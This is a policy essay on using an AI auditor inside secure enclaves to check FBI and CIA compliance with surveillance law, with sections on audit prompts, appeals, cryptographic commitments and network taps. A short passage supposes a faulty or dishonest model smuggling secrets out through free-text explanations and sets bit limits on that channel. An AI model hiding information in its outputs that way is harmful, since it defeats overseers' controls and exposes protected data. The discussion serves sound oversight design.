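Norway and the Netherlands have specialist bodies that are closer to what an AI auditor would need. Norway's parliament elects the EOS Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence and security services and can search their archives and computer systems itself. The committee's decisions about what to examine are legally binding. An official who disagrees may record a reasoned protest, but the inspection goes ahead. Some of the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive material, such as the identities of its sources, receives special treatment. The committee cannot give the services orders, so it relies on its reports to parliament.

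The Dutch government appoints the members of the CTIVD, the country's review committee, after the lower house of parliament recommends candidates. The intelligence services must give the committee direct access to the data they process. Since July 2024, a temporary law on investigations of hostile states' cyber programmes has also let the committee order the services to stop certain operations and destroy the data. Ministers can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

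Direct access matters even more for software than for a human inspector, who can at least read printed files in a reading room. An overseer that already has direct access to the agency's systems could test an AI auditor there without first winning a legal battle over access. In the American system, the intelligence committees should probably own the auditor, with GAO supplying the technical staff. Congress would have to give them by statute the same right to records that the inspector general has, but without letting the director stop the audit. The executive would probably fight this as hard as it fought the much milder GAO language in 2010.

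### What OpenAI and Forethought have put forward

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would provide $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to democratic oversight bodies. Over the following year, it plans to pilot tools that help authorised reviewers examine records of AI-assisted government decisions, including what officials gave a model, what it produced and which other software it used. The participating institutions, not OpenAI, would control the evidence and findings, and only authorised government officials could see them.

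A legislature should insist on the same control over evidence with any vendor. But the initiative covers only the government's use of AI, which is narrower than what this auditor would need to cover. It would exclude a search that an FBI analyst types into an ordinary database. OpenAI also supplies models to the Defense Department, so an overseer using its tools would depend on a company with a commercial interest in one of the departments under review. OpenAI intends to make the tools work with other companies' models where feasible, which would make it easier to switch.

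Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, proposes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* that the law require comprehensive logging of government AI use and treat the logs as federal records. Software would automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, ideally something like the FISA court or a congressional committee. GAO would get more capacity to audit AI in national security. Forethought argues that AI systems could be easier to audit than people because they write out much of their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check.

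Agencies now decide for themselves whether an incident is worth reporting, and automatic flags would remove that decision. But a logging rule limited to AI would not have caught the FBI's participants filter, which was a feature of a conventional search system. Such a law should cover any software that searches protected data, whether or not it is classed as AI.

### What has to happen after a finding

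Congress has required the intelligence agencies to produce audited annual accounts since 2014. Only one has ever received a clean opinion, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. The accountants who examined the director's own office for fiscal year 2025 could not obtain enough evidence to give any opinion. The Federation of American Scientists reported that when officials were drafting the GAO directive, the CIA had already received the same result, and the NSA and two other agencies were not ready for an audit. These audits have in effect been inconclusive for years while the agencies carried on much as before, and the same could easily happen with an AI auditor.

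A finding therefore needs to start a process whether or not anyone is keen to pursue it. A person should check the finding first, because the auditor will make mistakes. Suppose that 1.5 per cent of the 7,413 US-person queries the FBI ran in 2025 broke the rules, and that the auditor caught all of these roughly 111 violations. If it also wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the compliant queries, it would add about 146 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong. A cleared reviewer who spent half an hour on each of the 257 flagged queries could check them all in a little over three weeks of full-time work.

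The reviewer needs a right to see the underlying files. The statute should grant this right, since an agency that has just received a bad finding has good reason to negotiate slowly. The right need not cover all the records. The reviewer would open a few hundred files out of thousands, so most of the secrecy that made the auditor attractive would remain.

The auditor's demands also need a deadline. The 2011 directive gives agencies 60 days to respond in writing to GAO's recommendations, which seems reasonable for explaining a violation but far too long for handing over an existing file. The existing fast procedure for reaching Congress would not help. An intelligence employee can report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible, and the director then has seven days to forward a credible complaint. Only current and former employees and contractors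 may use this procedure, so a law would have to open it to an auditor's findings. Few complaints have got through it recently, either. In the six months to March 2026, the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community received seven and sent none to the committees under the procedure. It rejected three, two came from people who were not eligible, one person withdrew and one case was still open.

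The penalty is the hardest part to design. It would be better to penalise the agency for missing the deadline to produce the file or explain it, which anyone can verify, than to punish it automatically whenever the model reports a violation. Automatic punishment would be unfair, given the false alarms, and would leave a legal judgement to software. An FBI office that missed the deadline might lose its authority to run US-person queries until it answered, with an exception for emergencies.

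Congress probably could not let GAO impose that penalty. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Comptroller General could not exercise executive power, because Congress could remove him from office. Giving the job to committee staff would be risky for the same reason. Congress could instead write the penalty into the statute and let a court decide whether the agency had met its deadline.

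### If Congress would rather not know

Some critics think Congress already has enough information but lacks the will to use it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in 2006 that Congress had all the tools it needed for intelligence oversight and was "simply not using them". The Federation of American Scientists' *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence is Broken* (2006) backed this up with an example. The Senate Judiciary Committee had held several public hearings on the NSA's warrantless surveillance inside the United States, but the Senate Intelligence Committee had held none.

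The history of GAO supports the critics. Congress gave way in 2010 even though one party controlled both chambers and the White House. Dodaro told appropriators in 2018, 2019 and 2020 that GAO needed more help from Congress or the intelligence committees to get the agencies to cooperate, and McClanahan was still asking for the law to change in 2022. The committees could have demanded that cooperation at any point without any new secret information.

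But political will alone would not have exposed the FBI's participants filter. A determined committee might have found it by asking for a demonstration of the software, but only if it already suspected something. Specific findings can also create political will. Most members of Congress will never hold a hearing on whether the FBI's search procedures are adequate in general, but they would find it much harder to ignore 41 improper searches in one field office.

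An auditor could also make an uninterested legislature worse at oversight. A committee that wants to avoid a fight with a president of its own party could cite a "compliant" finding as a reason not to look further, even if the auditor had answered only a narrow question.

The politics will soon be more favourable. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Curlee, 2026, *After Good Faith*), so from January the committees will have chairs with a partisan reason to investigate the executive. Forethought anticipated this incentive and suggests attaching new oversight rules to the annual intelligence and defence bills, which it considers certain to pass. The incentive will weaken whenever one party again holds both branches, so the new majority would do well to make follow-up mandatory before then.

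The intelligence bill is a less reliable vehicle than Forethought suggests. Congress passed no intelligence bill for two consecutive years in the mid-2000s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Bill Would Enable GAO to Aid Intelligence Oversight* (2006). The 2010 bill passed only after Congress had left the question of GAO's access to the Director of National Intelligence. The defence bill is harder for a president to veto, but the new majority would still need either the President's signature or two-thirds of each chamber.

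## Agreeing the questions, the prompt and the permitted answers

A committee with the power to run an auditor would still have to decide what to ask it. "Did the FBI obey Section 702?" is too vague for a person or a model to answer reliably. The audit plan has to turn the law into questions about particular records, and small differences in wording can change the verdict.

For each of the 7,413 US-person queries in the FBI's latest annual count, the committee wants to know whether the FBI employee recorded a reason before searching, whether someone with the authority approved the search, and whether the reason was good enough.

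### From a legal duty to a list of checks

An ordinary computer program could answer most of the first two questions by checking that the box for the reason contains text and that the approval came before the search. Somebody would still have to write the details of the rules into the plan. For example, the 2024 law allows either a supervisor or a lawyer to approve a search, but the FBI currently accepts approval only from lawyers. Approvals expire after 180 days under FBI policy, searches about politicians or the media also need the Deputy Director's consent, and emergencies are exempt.

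A recorded reason can also be worthless. From 2019 the FBI's software let staff pick a justification from a menu, which would have passed any audit that checked only whether the field contained text. The FISA court doubted that this was effective, and in 2021 the FBI made staff write their own explanations. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the share of reviewed searches that failed the legal test then fell from about 9.4 per cent in 2021 to 3.1 per cent in 2022, although other reforms took effect around the same time.

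The third question needs judgement. The employee must have specific facts suggesting that the search is "reasonably likely" to find foreign intelligence, and must design the search to avoid pulling in other material. In 2018 the FISA court found that the FBI and the Justice Department lawyers who reviewed its searches understood "reasonably likely" differently. A model could apply one reading more consistently than they did, but somebody would have to choose it.

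The Justice Department's reviews provide a way to test the three questions. Its lawyers examined about 9,089 US-person queries from the year after April 2024 and found that 127 broke the rules.

| What went wrong | Searches | Would the three questions catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| No lawyer's approval | 49 | Yes |
| Typing error in the search term | 37 | Probably not |
| Too few facts to justify the search | 18 | Yes, if the auditor judges well |
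| Search broader than the approved one | 13 | Probably not |
| No Deputy Director's approval for a media search | 7 | Only if the plan includes this rule |
| Written explanation too thin, although the facts existed | 3 | Yes, if the auditor reads the explanation |

The three questions could miss 50 of the 127 violations, because none of them covers whether the employee ran the search that the lawyer had approved. A fourth check, comparing the search with the approval form, would catch most of these and needs no judgement. It would also help with the seven media searches, which the employee had identified as sensitive on the form but not in the search system. An auditor that read only the search log would probably have passed them.

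The plan also has to define what the auditor counts. The figure of 7,413 covers December 2024 to November 2025 and counts each search term once, however many times FBI staff searched for it (ODNI, 2026). If they searched for the same email address six times, the auditor would need to check all six searches, because the approval might have expired before the last one. But if an employee runs 50 searches as a batch and only one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50 as US-person queries. An auditor that reported a percentage without saying which unit it used could make the same conduct look better or worse.

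### How well a model might judge the reasons

There seems to be no public test of how well AI models judge the FBI's written justifications, and the records needed for one are classified. Some indirect evidence comes from research funding, where models also compare a document with a written standard. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites a study in which models' scores for research proposals only partly matched those of human experts. The models' scores also varied with a proposal's length, its framing and signs of which institution it came from.

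A current model may do considerably better with FBI justifications, because they are much shorter than research proposals and the legal test is narrower than scientific merit. But a similar bias would be a problem here, because an analyst who wrote at length and with confidence could pass with weaker facts than a colleague who wrote two blunt sentences.

An overall accuracy figure would not show whether the auditor works, because bad justifications are so rare. Only 18 of the 9,089 searches failed for lack of facts, so an auditor that approved every justification would have been right 99.8 per cent of the time on this question. The committee needs to know what share of real violations the auditor reports (its sensitivity) and how often it flags lawful searches.

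Most of those 18 searches failed because the FBI had too little evidence either that the person under investigation used the phone number or address, or that the person was connected to a foreign power. The prompt could ask about each connection separately and tell the model to identify the sentence that supports it. A missing connection is easier to spot than an "inadequate" reason, and a human reviewer can check the model's answer more quickly.

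A committee would do better to test the auditor against a sample of searches judged by a few cleared lawyers from outside the executive than against the Justice Department's past decisions. Those decisions could serve as an answer key, since the department's lawyers identified tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. But a high score would show only that the model agreed with the department, whose judgement the committee also wants to check.

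### One question, two verdicts

The prompt matters as much as the model because a good model will faithfully apply a bad instruction. Suppose a lawyer approves a search for "m.farouk", and the analyst types "m.faruok" by mistake. Here are two reasonable ways to ask about it:

- Did the analyst have specific facts suggesting that a search for this person would find foreign intelligence?
- Did the analyst have specific facts suggesting that this search term, exactly as typed, would find foreign intelligence?

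The answer to the first question is yes, but the answer to the second is no, because the analyst knew nothing about "m.faruok", who might be a stranger. The Justice Department uses the second wording. It said 68 searches failed the basic legal test, 37 of them only because of typing errors, so the first wording would have cut the total to 31. A committee could reasonably prefer either total, but it should know which wording was used.

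Leaving out an exception can do more damage. In the year of the 7,413 queries, the FBI ran 1,081 searches about Americans solely to find evidence of crimes, all to meet its duty to disclose evidence in court cases. The law allows these searches even though their purpose is not foreign intelligence. An auditor told to flag every search without a foreign intelligence purpose would flag all 1,081, making the hundred or so real violations hard to find.

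Whether a search broke the rules can also depend on its date. One FBI employee broke them by searching for junk messages to mark as irrelevant, but on 17 September 2024 the court approved new rules that allow such searches. A plan covering 2024 would have to give the auditor both sets of rules and tell it which applied on each day.

The courts have already settled a dispute of this kind. The law requires the FBI to keep a record of each US-person search term. The FBI recorded its search terms but did not mark which ones concerned Americans. An auditor could have answered yes every time if asked whether the FBI had recorded each term, but would have answered no if asked whether it had recorded which terms were about Americans. The FISA court ruled that the FBI's approach broke the law, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from it, agreed.

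A committee can test for this problem by having the auditor answer several wordings of each question and report how many verdicts change. If only 12 of 7,413 change, the wording hardly matters, but if 900 change, the committee and the agency have a legal disagreement to resolve before anybody relies on the result.

### Who gets to read the prompt

If the prompt is public, law professors and campaigners can look for missing exceptions and try the questions on invented cases. The main argument against publishing it is that people who know the test may tailor what they write to pass it, which is why Bicakci wants to hide scoring instructions from grant applicants. This risk is serious only for the question about adequate reasons. For the mechanical questions, learning to pass mostly means obeying the law. The audit has worked, for example, if FBI staff learn that the auditor checks for a lawyer's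 approval and then always get one.

The committee could instead classify the prompt and show it to cleared staff. Congress already handles some documents this way. In June 2026, Wyden (2026) left a classified letter about the FISA court's March opinion at the Senate's security office and urged senators and their cleared staff to read it. But few people could read a classified prompt, and they could not ask an outside expert whether it was fair. FBI staff also have clearances, so the committee would need a separate rule limiting who at the FBI could see the prompt.

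A third option is a commitment, in which the committee writes the prompt, adds a long random string and runs both through a standard function that produces a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint before the audit and keeps the prompt and string secret. Changing even a comma in the prompt would produce a different fingerprint, and the random string stops anyone from finding the prompt by testing guesses. When the committee later reveals the prompt and the string, anyone can run them through the same function and check that the result matches the published fingerprint.

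This would stop either side from quietly changing the question after seeing the answer. Bicakci proposes a fuller version, in which secure hardware signs a record linking the document, the model, the scoring instructions and the result. Neither method can show that the instructions were good, because a prompt that left out the exception for court cases would still have a valid fingerprint.

A mixture is probably best. The committee could publish the mechanical questions, show the prompt on adequate reasons to cleared staff from both parties, and publish a fingerprint of the whole plan in advance. Once it had replaced a prompt, it could release the old one with any real secrets removed.

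### When the meaning of the law is secret

An auditor can also use the right wording but give it a meaning that Congress never intended. In a speech in March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden warned of "secret law" about Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy, and said that every administration he had asked to declassify the matter had refused (Schneier, 2026, *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*). According to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate in April that several administrations had relied on this interpretation of the law, which is not public.

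Wyden has been right about this sort of thing before. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* describes a similar warning he gave in 2011 about a secret reinterpretation of surveillance law. In 2013, he tried to make the Director of National Intelligence acknowledge a huge programme for collecting phone records, months before Edward Snowden's leaks revealed it (The Intercept, 2026).

The phone-records programme shows how an AI auditor could mislead a legislature without making a mistake. The law let the government obtain records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The government secretly persuaded the FISA court that the word could cover the phone records of nearly everyone in the country. An auditor given that definition would have reported that the programme collected only relevant records. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not authorised this collection.

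The audit plan should therefore list the definition of every important legal term and its source, whether the statute, a court or an agency's lawyers. If a definition is classified, the committee should at least learn that it exists and have cleared staff read it. The 2024 law requires the executive to review important FISA court opinions for release within 180 days, but that requirement does not cover a legal memo that an agency writes for itself.

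The committee could also run the audit twice, first with the agency's definitions and then with only the published law. Suppose the auditor found 41 violations the first time and 2,600 the second. The committee would learn that many searches counted as compliant only under the agency's definitions, without seeing those definitions. The gap would give the committee a good reason to demand them, but it would not prove that the agency was wrong, because published law is often vague and the model might have misread it.

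The FBI's participants filter also depended on a disputed definition of "query". Just Security argues that the filter's searches plainly met the statutory definition. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told The American Prospect that Congress should redefine the term to prevent such creative interpretations. Unlike an auditor's other clients, Congress can rewrite the rule being checked, and a clearer definition would also help human reviewers.

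### The auditor in a box

A small open-source prototype called the "auditor in a box", intended mainly for AI companies and their customers, shows how two parties that distrust each other could agree on a plan and run it. The prototype runs a freely available model inside a secure enclave, which enforces the plan by blocking anything else from running.

One side drafts the plan and the other edits it until both are satisfied. Both sides sign it, and neither can change it alone. They then encrypt their private data so that only the enclave can read it, and each side receives the outputs that the plan allows.

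In the developers' main example, an AI company wants to check a customer's conversations for dangerous uses, such as attempts to make a biological weapon. The customer fears the company will look for other things, such as political opinions. The enclave first runs a scope check, in which a model compares the company's private questions with its published monitoring policy. If the questions go beyond the policy, the process stops. Otherwise, the model applies them to the conversations. A filter then removes personal details and blocks results about very small groups before the company sees anything.

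The scope check could ease the conflict between a committee that wants to hide its prompt and an agency that wants to read it. The two sides could publish a short mandate, such as "check the approval and justification of US-person queries", and let the enclave compare the hidden prompt with it. A question about an informant's identity would fail the check. But the FBI would be relying on another model's judgement, so it would probably also want a cleared official outside the investigation to read the prompt.

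The two-signature requirement suits a legislature poorly because it lets the agency veto any question. An intelligence agency should not be able to refuse oversight the way a company can refuse a contract. Congress could give the agency a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to object to a draft plan. After that, the committee's version would take effect unless a judge agreed that it endangered a real secret.

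### Appeals against a wrong finding

In the prototype, a wrongly flagged party can appeal. It has a limited time to submit more evidence or propose a better question that addresses the same concern. The model reviews the appeal inside the enclave, so the evidence stays secret, and it follows instructions that both sides have signed. For example, if the auditor reported that a search had no approval, the FBI could submit an approval form that an employee had misfiled.

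The developers argue that this works because an innocent party will have evidence to clear itself and a guilty one will not. If appeals were easy, the two sides could also set the auditor to flag possible violations more readily, so that it missed fewer of them but raised more false alarms.

That argument is too optimistic for an intelligence agency, which could write a missing justification after the search. An appeal should count only evidence that demonstrably existed before the search, and it should address the specific charge. In three of the Justice Department's 127 cases, the employee had enough facts to search but had not written them down properly. Producing those facts later would show that the search was justified, but the employee would still have broken the rule about written explanations.

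A dishonest party could also keep submitting slightly different appeals until one worked. The prototype therefore keeps a permanent public ledger of every appeal and every rejection, with a few words describing each successful correction. Someone searching for a loophole would leave a long list of failures, unlike an honest party with an occasional successful appeal. For intelligence records, the ledger should go to the committee and use fixed codes, because even a few words from the model could reveal something secret. The codes would need care because the developers' sample entry is "Corrected a misspelled name", and in an FBI search a misspelled name may be the violation.

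If the auditor wrongly marks a search "compliant", nobody challenges the result. The agency has no reason to, and the committee does not know which files to question. A security-cleared reviewer should therefore examine a random sample of the searches the auditor passed, as well as those it flagged.

### How much an answer can give away

The permitted answers limit how much secret information can leave the enclave, even if the model malfunctions. This information is usually measured in bits, and a yes-or-no answer can convey at most one bit. An auditor that gives one such answer a week can therefore release at most 52 bits a year. If there are more possible answers, the limit for each answer, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of their number. For example, a finding that names one of ten rules and one of four levels of severity has 40 possible values, so it can convey at most about 5.3 bits.

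The table applies this to a year in which the auditor reports 111 violations, as in the earlier example of false alarms.

| What the committee receives | Most it could reveal in a year | What the committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no each week | 52 bits | Ask what went wrong in a particular week |
| One total for the year | About 13 bits | Compare one year with another |
| Rule and severity of each violation | About 590 bits | See which rules cause the trouble |
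| The same, plus each search's number in the log | About 2,000 bits | Send a reviewer to the right files |
| A 500-word explanation of each violation | Up to about 2.7 million bits | Understand and challenge the findings |

The last figure assumes about 3,000 characters per explanation, stored at 8 bits each. Ordinary English carries much less information than that, but a faulty or dishonest model need not write ordinary English. A single explanation could hold more than a hundred email addresses. Free text has no inherent limit, and even with a cap on its length it could carry far too much information to keep a secret safe.

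Counting bits can also make the plan look safer than it is. One bit is enough to answer "Is this person an informant?", so the scope check has to control the questions as well. Thirteen well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out any one of 7,413 searches, because their combined answers can distinguish 8,192 possibilities. The plan therefore needs a yearly limit across all its questions.

The same limits also restrict what the committee learns. A weekly yes or no would protect the FBI's secrets very well, but a committee that received "no" would not know whether one analyst had forgotten a form or a whole office was searching for journalists. It would have to ask the FBI, and so depend on the agency's own account, which the auditor was supposed to prevent.

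The log number is the most useful addition relative to what it reveals. An outsider could learn almost nothing from it, since the log stays secret, but a cleared reviewer could use it to open the right file. The auditor could also write its full explanation, provided that it stays encrypted on the FBI's system for the reviewer to read there. The committee would then receive the rule, the severity and the log number, along with "cannot tell" and a reason code where a record was missing or the law was unclear. If a third of the answers were "cannot tell", that alone would justify a hearing.

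## Making sure the records are complete and genuine

A log number is useful to a reviewer only if the file it refers to exists and hasn't been tampered with. An auditor that judges every record correctly can still be wrong about whether the agency complied if an event was never logged, if someone altered or destroyed the record, or if the agency chose which records to hand over.

The records of the CIA's secret detention programme, which ran from 2002 to January 2009, were incomplete. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) reports that the CIA destroyed videotapes of its interrogations in 2005. A prison code-named COBALT held more than half of the 119 known detainees, but the CIA kept few formal records of them. The committee also found that the CIA never counted its detainees accurately. When the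 committee asked for documents, CIA contractors read every page before the committee's staff could see it.

Cryptography can expose a change to a record if someone outside the agency received the record's fingerprint before the change. It can also make selective disclosure harder, because an agency that has committed to 10,000 records cannot later present 9,000 of them as the full set. It cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as an FBI search made using the participants filter.

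### A reading room on the CIA's network

The Senate staff who investigated the CIA's detention programme worked on computers that the CIA owned and ran, as an AI auditor probably would. The inquiry grew out of the CIA's destruction of interrogation tapes, which The New York Times revealed in December 2007. The CIA's director then assured the committee that written cables described the interrogations well enough, and let two committee staff read them. Dianne Feinstein, who became the committee's chairman in 2009, later told the Senate in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (2014) that the cables described far harsher treatment than the CIA had admitted, and that the committee voted 14 to 1 in March 2009 for a full investigation.

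The committee wanted the documents sent to its own offices. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, who as a congressman had fought for GAO's access to the agency, offered a reading room in northern Virginia instead. In a letter of 2 June 2009, the committee asked for a network drive that only its members and staff could use. Under its proposal, CIA technicians could maintain the system but could not share anything from it without the committee's permission. Panetta replied two days later that other CIA staff would also need access, to load documents and to review whatever the committee wanted to take away. The two sides never signed a final agreement, according to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015).

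The CIA eventually supplied 6.2 million pages, without an index. Its contractors had first read each page several times, looking for irrelevant material and anything the President might want to withhold. The Senate Intelligence Committee's minority, in its published dissent, cited a CIA estimate that the study had cost more than $40 million.

In May 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents had vanished from their system. CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. Feinstein learned that the CIA had withdrawn about 870 documents or pages in February and about 50 more in May. The CIA apologised. Its own review board later counted 926 documents, all removed in May, and said the CIA had released them by mistake before checking whether the President could claim a right to keep them confidential.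 The CIA returned most of them after the White House reviewed them.

The same year, the staff's search tool turned up drafts of the "Panetta review", an internal CIA summary of the documents. The drafts acknowledged significant wrongdoing. Most later disappeared from the system too, but the staff had already made copies. In June 2013 the CIA formally disputed findings in the committee's study that matched its own drafts. The staff then blacked out the names and locations that the two sides had agreed to protect in a printed portion of the review, and took it to a safe in the Senate.

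When Feinstein asked for the complete review in late 2013, CIA officials suspected that her staff already had part of it. Between 9 and 12 January 2014, a CIA lawyer had three technicians use their administrator rights to look through the staff's drive three times, according to the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014). The CIA's director, John Brennan, ordered a halt on 14 January and told Feinstein the next day. The CIA's security office still ran a keyword search across the staff's emails after that and read some of them. In February the CIA reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

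Brennan at first dismissed the senators' complaints as "spurious allegations", according to PBS. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) then found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the staff's drive or caused others to do so. It also found that the accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information, and that the three technicians had not been candid with investigators. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation of either side. According to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, Brennan conceded in writing that the inspector general had found support for Feinstein's concern. The CIA released a redacted version of the inspector general's report several months after a campaign group sued for it, according to EPIC's *CIA Releases Redacted Report on Surveillance of Congress* (2015).

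The CIA's review board disagreed with its inspector general and recommended no discipline. It argued that no signed agreement forbade the searches, that CIA technicians had often searched the Senate side before, sometimes at the staff's request, and that users were warned at every login to expect no privacy. It said the CIA had wrongly read five emails, none of them substantive.

The inspector general has the better reading of the 2009 letters, because loading documents and fixing computers are very different from searching an overseer's files to find out what it knows. But the board also found that the CIA had never built the separate network the committee had asked for. The CIA kept all the documents in a shared database with access settings, and its technicians could see the entire system. An overseer hosting an AI auditor on an agency's computers should therefore get the terms signed,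 as the board recommended for future shared networks, and have its own technicians test the separation before any records go in.

### A fingerprint for every record

Commitments could have settled part of the 2010 dispute. As each document entered the reading room, a program could have computed its fingerprint and sent it to the Senate. When documents vanished, the staff could have proved which ones had been there, and when most of them came back, checked that nobody had edited them. The fingerprints would not have prevented the removal or covered pages that the contractors held back.

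A fingerprint can also be used to check that a surviving copy is unaltered. Government Executive (2016) reported that the CIA inspector general's office had accidentally destroyed its copy of the full Senate study. A CIA spokesman said that another copy was locked in a vault. If a fingerprint of the study had been published, anyone with access to the vault could have checked that copy against it.

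The FBI's search software would add a random string to each new log entry, compute the entry's fingerprint and send it directly to the committee. With a common method, each fingerprint is 32 bytes, so a million would fit in 32 megabytes. The committee would store them in an append-only ledger, a list that anyone with access can add to but nobody can edit. When the auditor ran months later, a program would recompute the fingerprints from the FBI's log. An edited entry would no longer match its fingerprint, and a deleted entry would leave a fingerprint with no matching entry.

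This would also help with appeals, because a justification written after the search would have a later fingerprint than the search itself.

A commitment proves that a record has not changed since its fingerprint reached the ledger, but not that the record is true or that the set of records is complete. If an analyst types a false reason, the system will preserve it, and if the software does not record an action, there is nothing to fingerprint. An agency that sends its fingerprints once a year also has up to a year to alter a record before committing to it.

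### Proving that a request matched a court order

An overseer with only fingerprints has to wait for somebody to open the records. Zero-knowledge proofs allow some checks while the records stay closed. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed such a system for ordinary criminal investigations, in which US judges secretly order technology companies to hand over customers' data. It works like this:

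1. A judge approves surveillance of an email address. The judge posts a fingerprint of the order on a public ledger, with the date on which its secrecy expires.
2. The police send their request to the company. They post a fingerprint of the request and a proof that it asks for the address in the judge's order.
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the fingerprint, then hands over the data. It posts a fingerprint of what it sent and a proof that this was only what the order covered.
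4. Anyone can check the proofs. When the secrecy expires, anyone can ask for the order and confirm that it matches the judge's fingerprint.

The proof in the second step concerns two public fingerprints, *c*₁ from the judge and *c*₂ from the police. The police prove that they know two addresses, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and two random strings, *r*₁ and *r*₂, such that *m*₁ with *r*₁ produces *c*₁, *m*₂ with *r*₂ produces *c*₂, and *m*₁ = *m*₂. They know *r*₁ because the judge includes it in the secret order. Whoever checks the proof learns that the addresses are the same but not what they are. If even the link to a particular order would reveal too much, the police can instead prove that their address matches the one in one of, say, 1,000 recent orders, without indicating which.

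Frankle and colleagues measured the system's performance on a single computer with 16 processor cores. Each proof was 287 bytes. Making one took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and checking one took a few milliseconds, or about a third of a second when it covered 1,000 orders. The system could also add up secret numbers from different courts. Each judge splits a number into twelve shares that are meaningless on their own and sends one to each of twelve appeal courts, which jointly compute the total without seeing any judge's figure. With simulated data from 1,000 judges, the appeal courts' part took less than 20 seconds. These times are trivial compared with the hours or days of paperwork behind a surveillance order.

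Creating the keys for these proofs involves secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. Several bodies, such as Congress, the FISA court and the agency, should therefore generate the keys together. The result is safe if at least one of them destroys its share of the secret.

The design does not fit Section 702 well, because the FISA court approves the rules for a year rather than each target, so there is usually no individual order for a request to match. The lawyer's approval of a US-person query is a closer equivalent. The FBI could prove that the term an analyst typed was the one the lawyer had approved. This check would catch most of the typing errors and overbroad searches that the Justice Department found in its reviews, without anyone opening a file. The model or a person would still have to judge whether the analyst had enough facts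 to justify the search.

The proofs also depend on honest logging. The police could post the fingerprint of a lawful request and send the company a different one. An honest company would notice, since it sees both, and could tell the judge. But if the police and the company colluded, they could post nothing or post consistent lies, and the system would not detect it. In that case Frankle and colleagues rely on a trial judge to ask for the documentation when the data turns up as evidence. Intelligence agencies might keep what they collect secret forever, so a trial judge might never ask for the documentation.

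In 2018 the team was looking for federal judges to help build a prototype, according to MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance*.

### When the rule is secret as well

Goldwasser and Park (2017) had already addressed a harder problem, in which the public may see neither the records nor the law that governs them. In their proposal, the government commits to its records and to the secret law, then proves in zero knowledge that the records comply with it. Nobody can back-date a record, and the government can delete records only in an accountable way, which would suit surveillance data that agencies must by law destroy after a few years. In one variant, an agency would automatically pay a fee for breaking a rule, while the record of the breach stayed secret.

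Secret rules are common enough to make fingerprinting them useful, and Congress writes some of them itself. Over 36 years it passed 68 statutes that refer to secret law in 94 classified annexes, according to research published by the Scholars Strategy Network. A committee could hold fingerprints of these annexes and of the agencies' classified legal interpretations. If government lawyers changed an interpretation, the new version would need a new fingerprint, so the committee would know about the change even if it could not read the text.

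But a proof of compliance doesn't show that the secret rule is adequate. Every record would comply with a rule that permitted everything, so someone with a security clearance and no stake in the programme still has to read the rule.

### Recording at the source

So far, the agency's own software has determined what counts as an event. An overseer could avoid this by attaching a separate device, called a network tap, to the cable between the analysts' computers and the database. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes network taps as part of a plan for rival countries to check what runs in each other's AI data centres. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and parts of the plan still need engineering tests.

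The tap copies everything that crosses the cable, computes fingerprints of small batches and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. It is too simple to interpret the traffic or run new software, which leaves little for an attacker to exploit. The data centre's owner keeps the original traffic and receives a copy of the tap's output, so it can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that the tap is not sending anything else.

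Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random and demands the traffic behind them. The owner feeds that traffic, in plaintext, into a sealed set of computers in its own building. If the traffic is missing or does not match its fingerprint, the owner fails the check. Otherwise, the sealed computers examine it and release only an answer in the agreed form. Since the owner cannot predict which fingerprints the verifier will choose, it has to keep all the traffic.

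In the FBI's case, the auditor would compare the search requests on the cable with the entries in the query log. A request with no log entry would be a serious finding. The participants filter would probably have produced thousands of unlogged requests, because each use started a new search of the raw data.

This kind of equipment is already in use. Cankaya notes that about 100 US communications providers use one supplier's tap to carry out lawful wiretaps. Government policy until May 2026 was for civilian agencies with the most advanced logging to keep complete copies of their network traffic for 72 hours, though an audit would need the copies kept for much longer.

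An intelligence agency would have good reasons to refuse the design as it stands. The traffic includes the search results, which are private messages that the law requires the agency to delete on schedule, so keeping a second copy for auditors would create a new privacy problem. The tap should therefore record only the requests going into the database, which are also far smaller than the results. Congress would have to permit the agency to keep those requests, and the keys to any encrypted traffic, until the audit was over.

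The number and timing of the fingerprints could also show when the agency was unusually busy. To hide this, the agency could pass them on in fixed-size batches at fixed times, padded with dummy fingerprints. Cankaya's plan already lets the owner relay the tap's output through its own equipment to remove hidden signals, while the tap checks that the owner has altered nothing.

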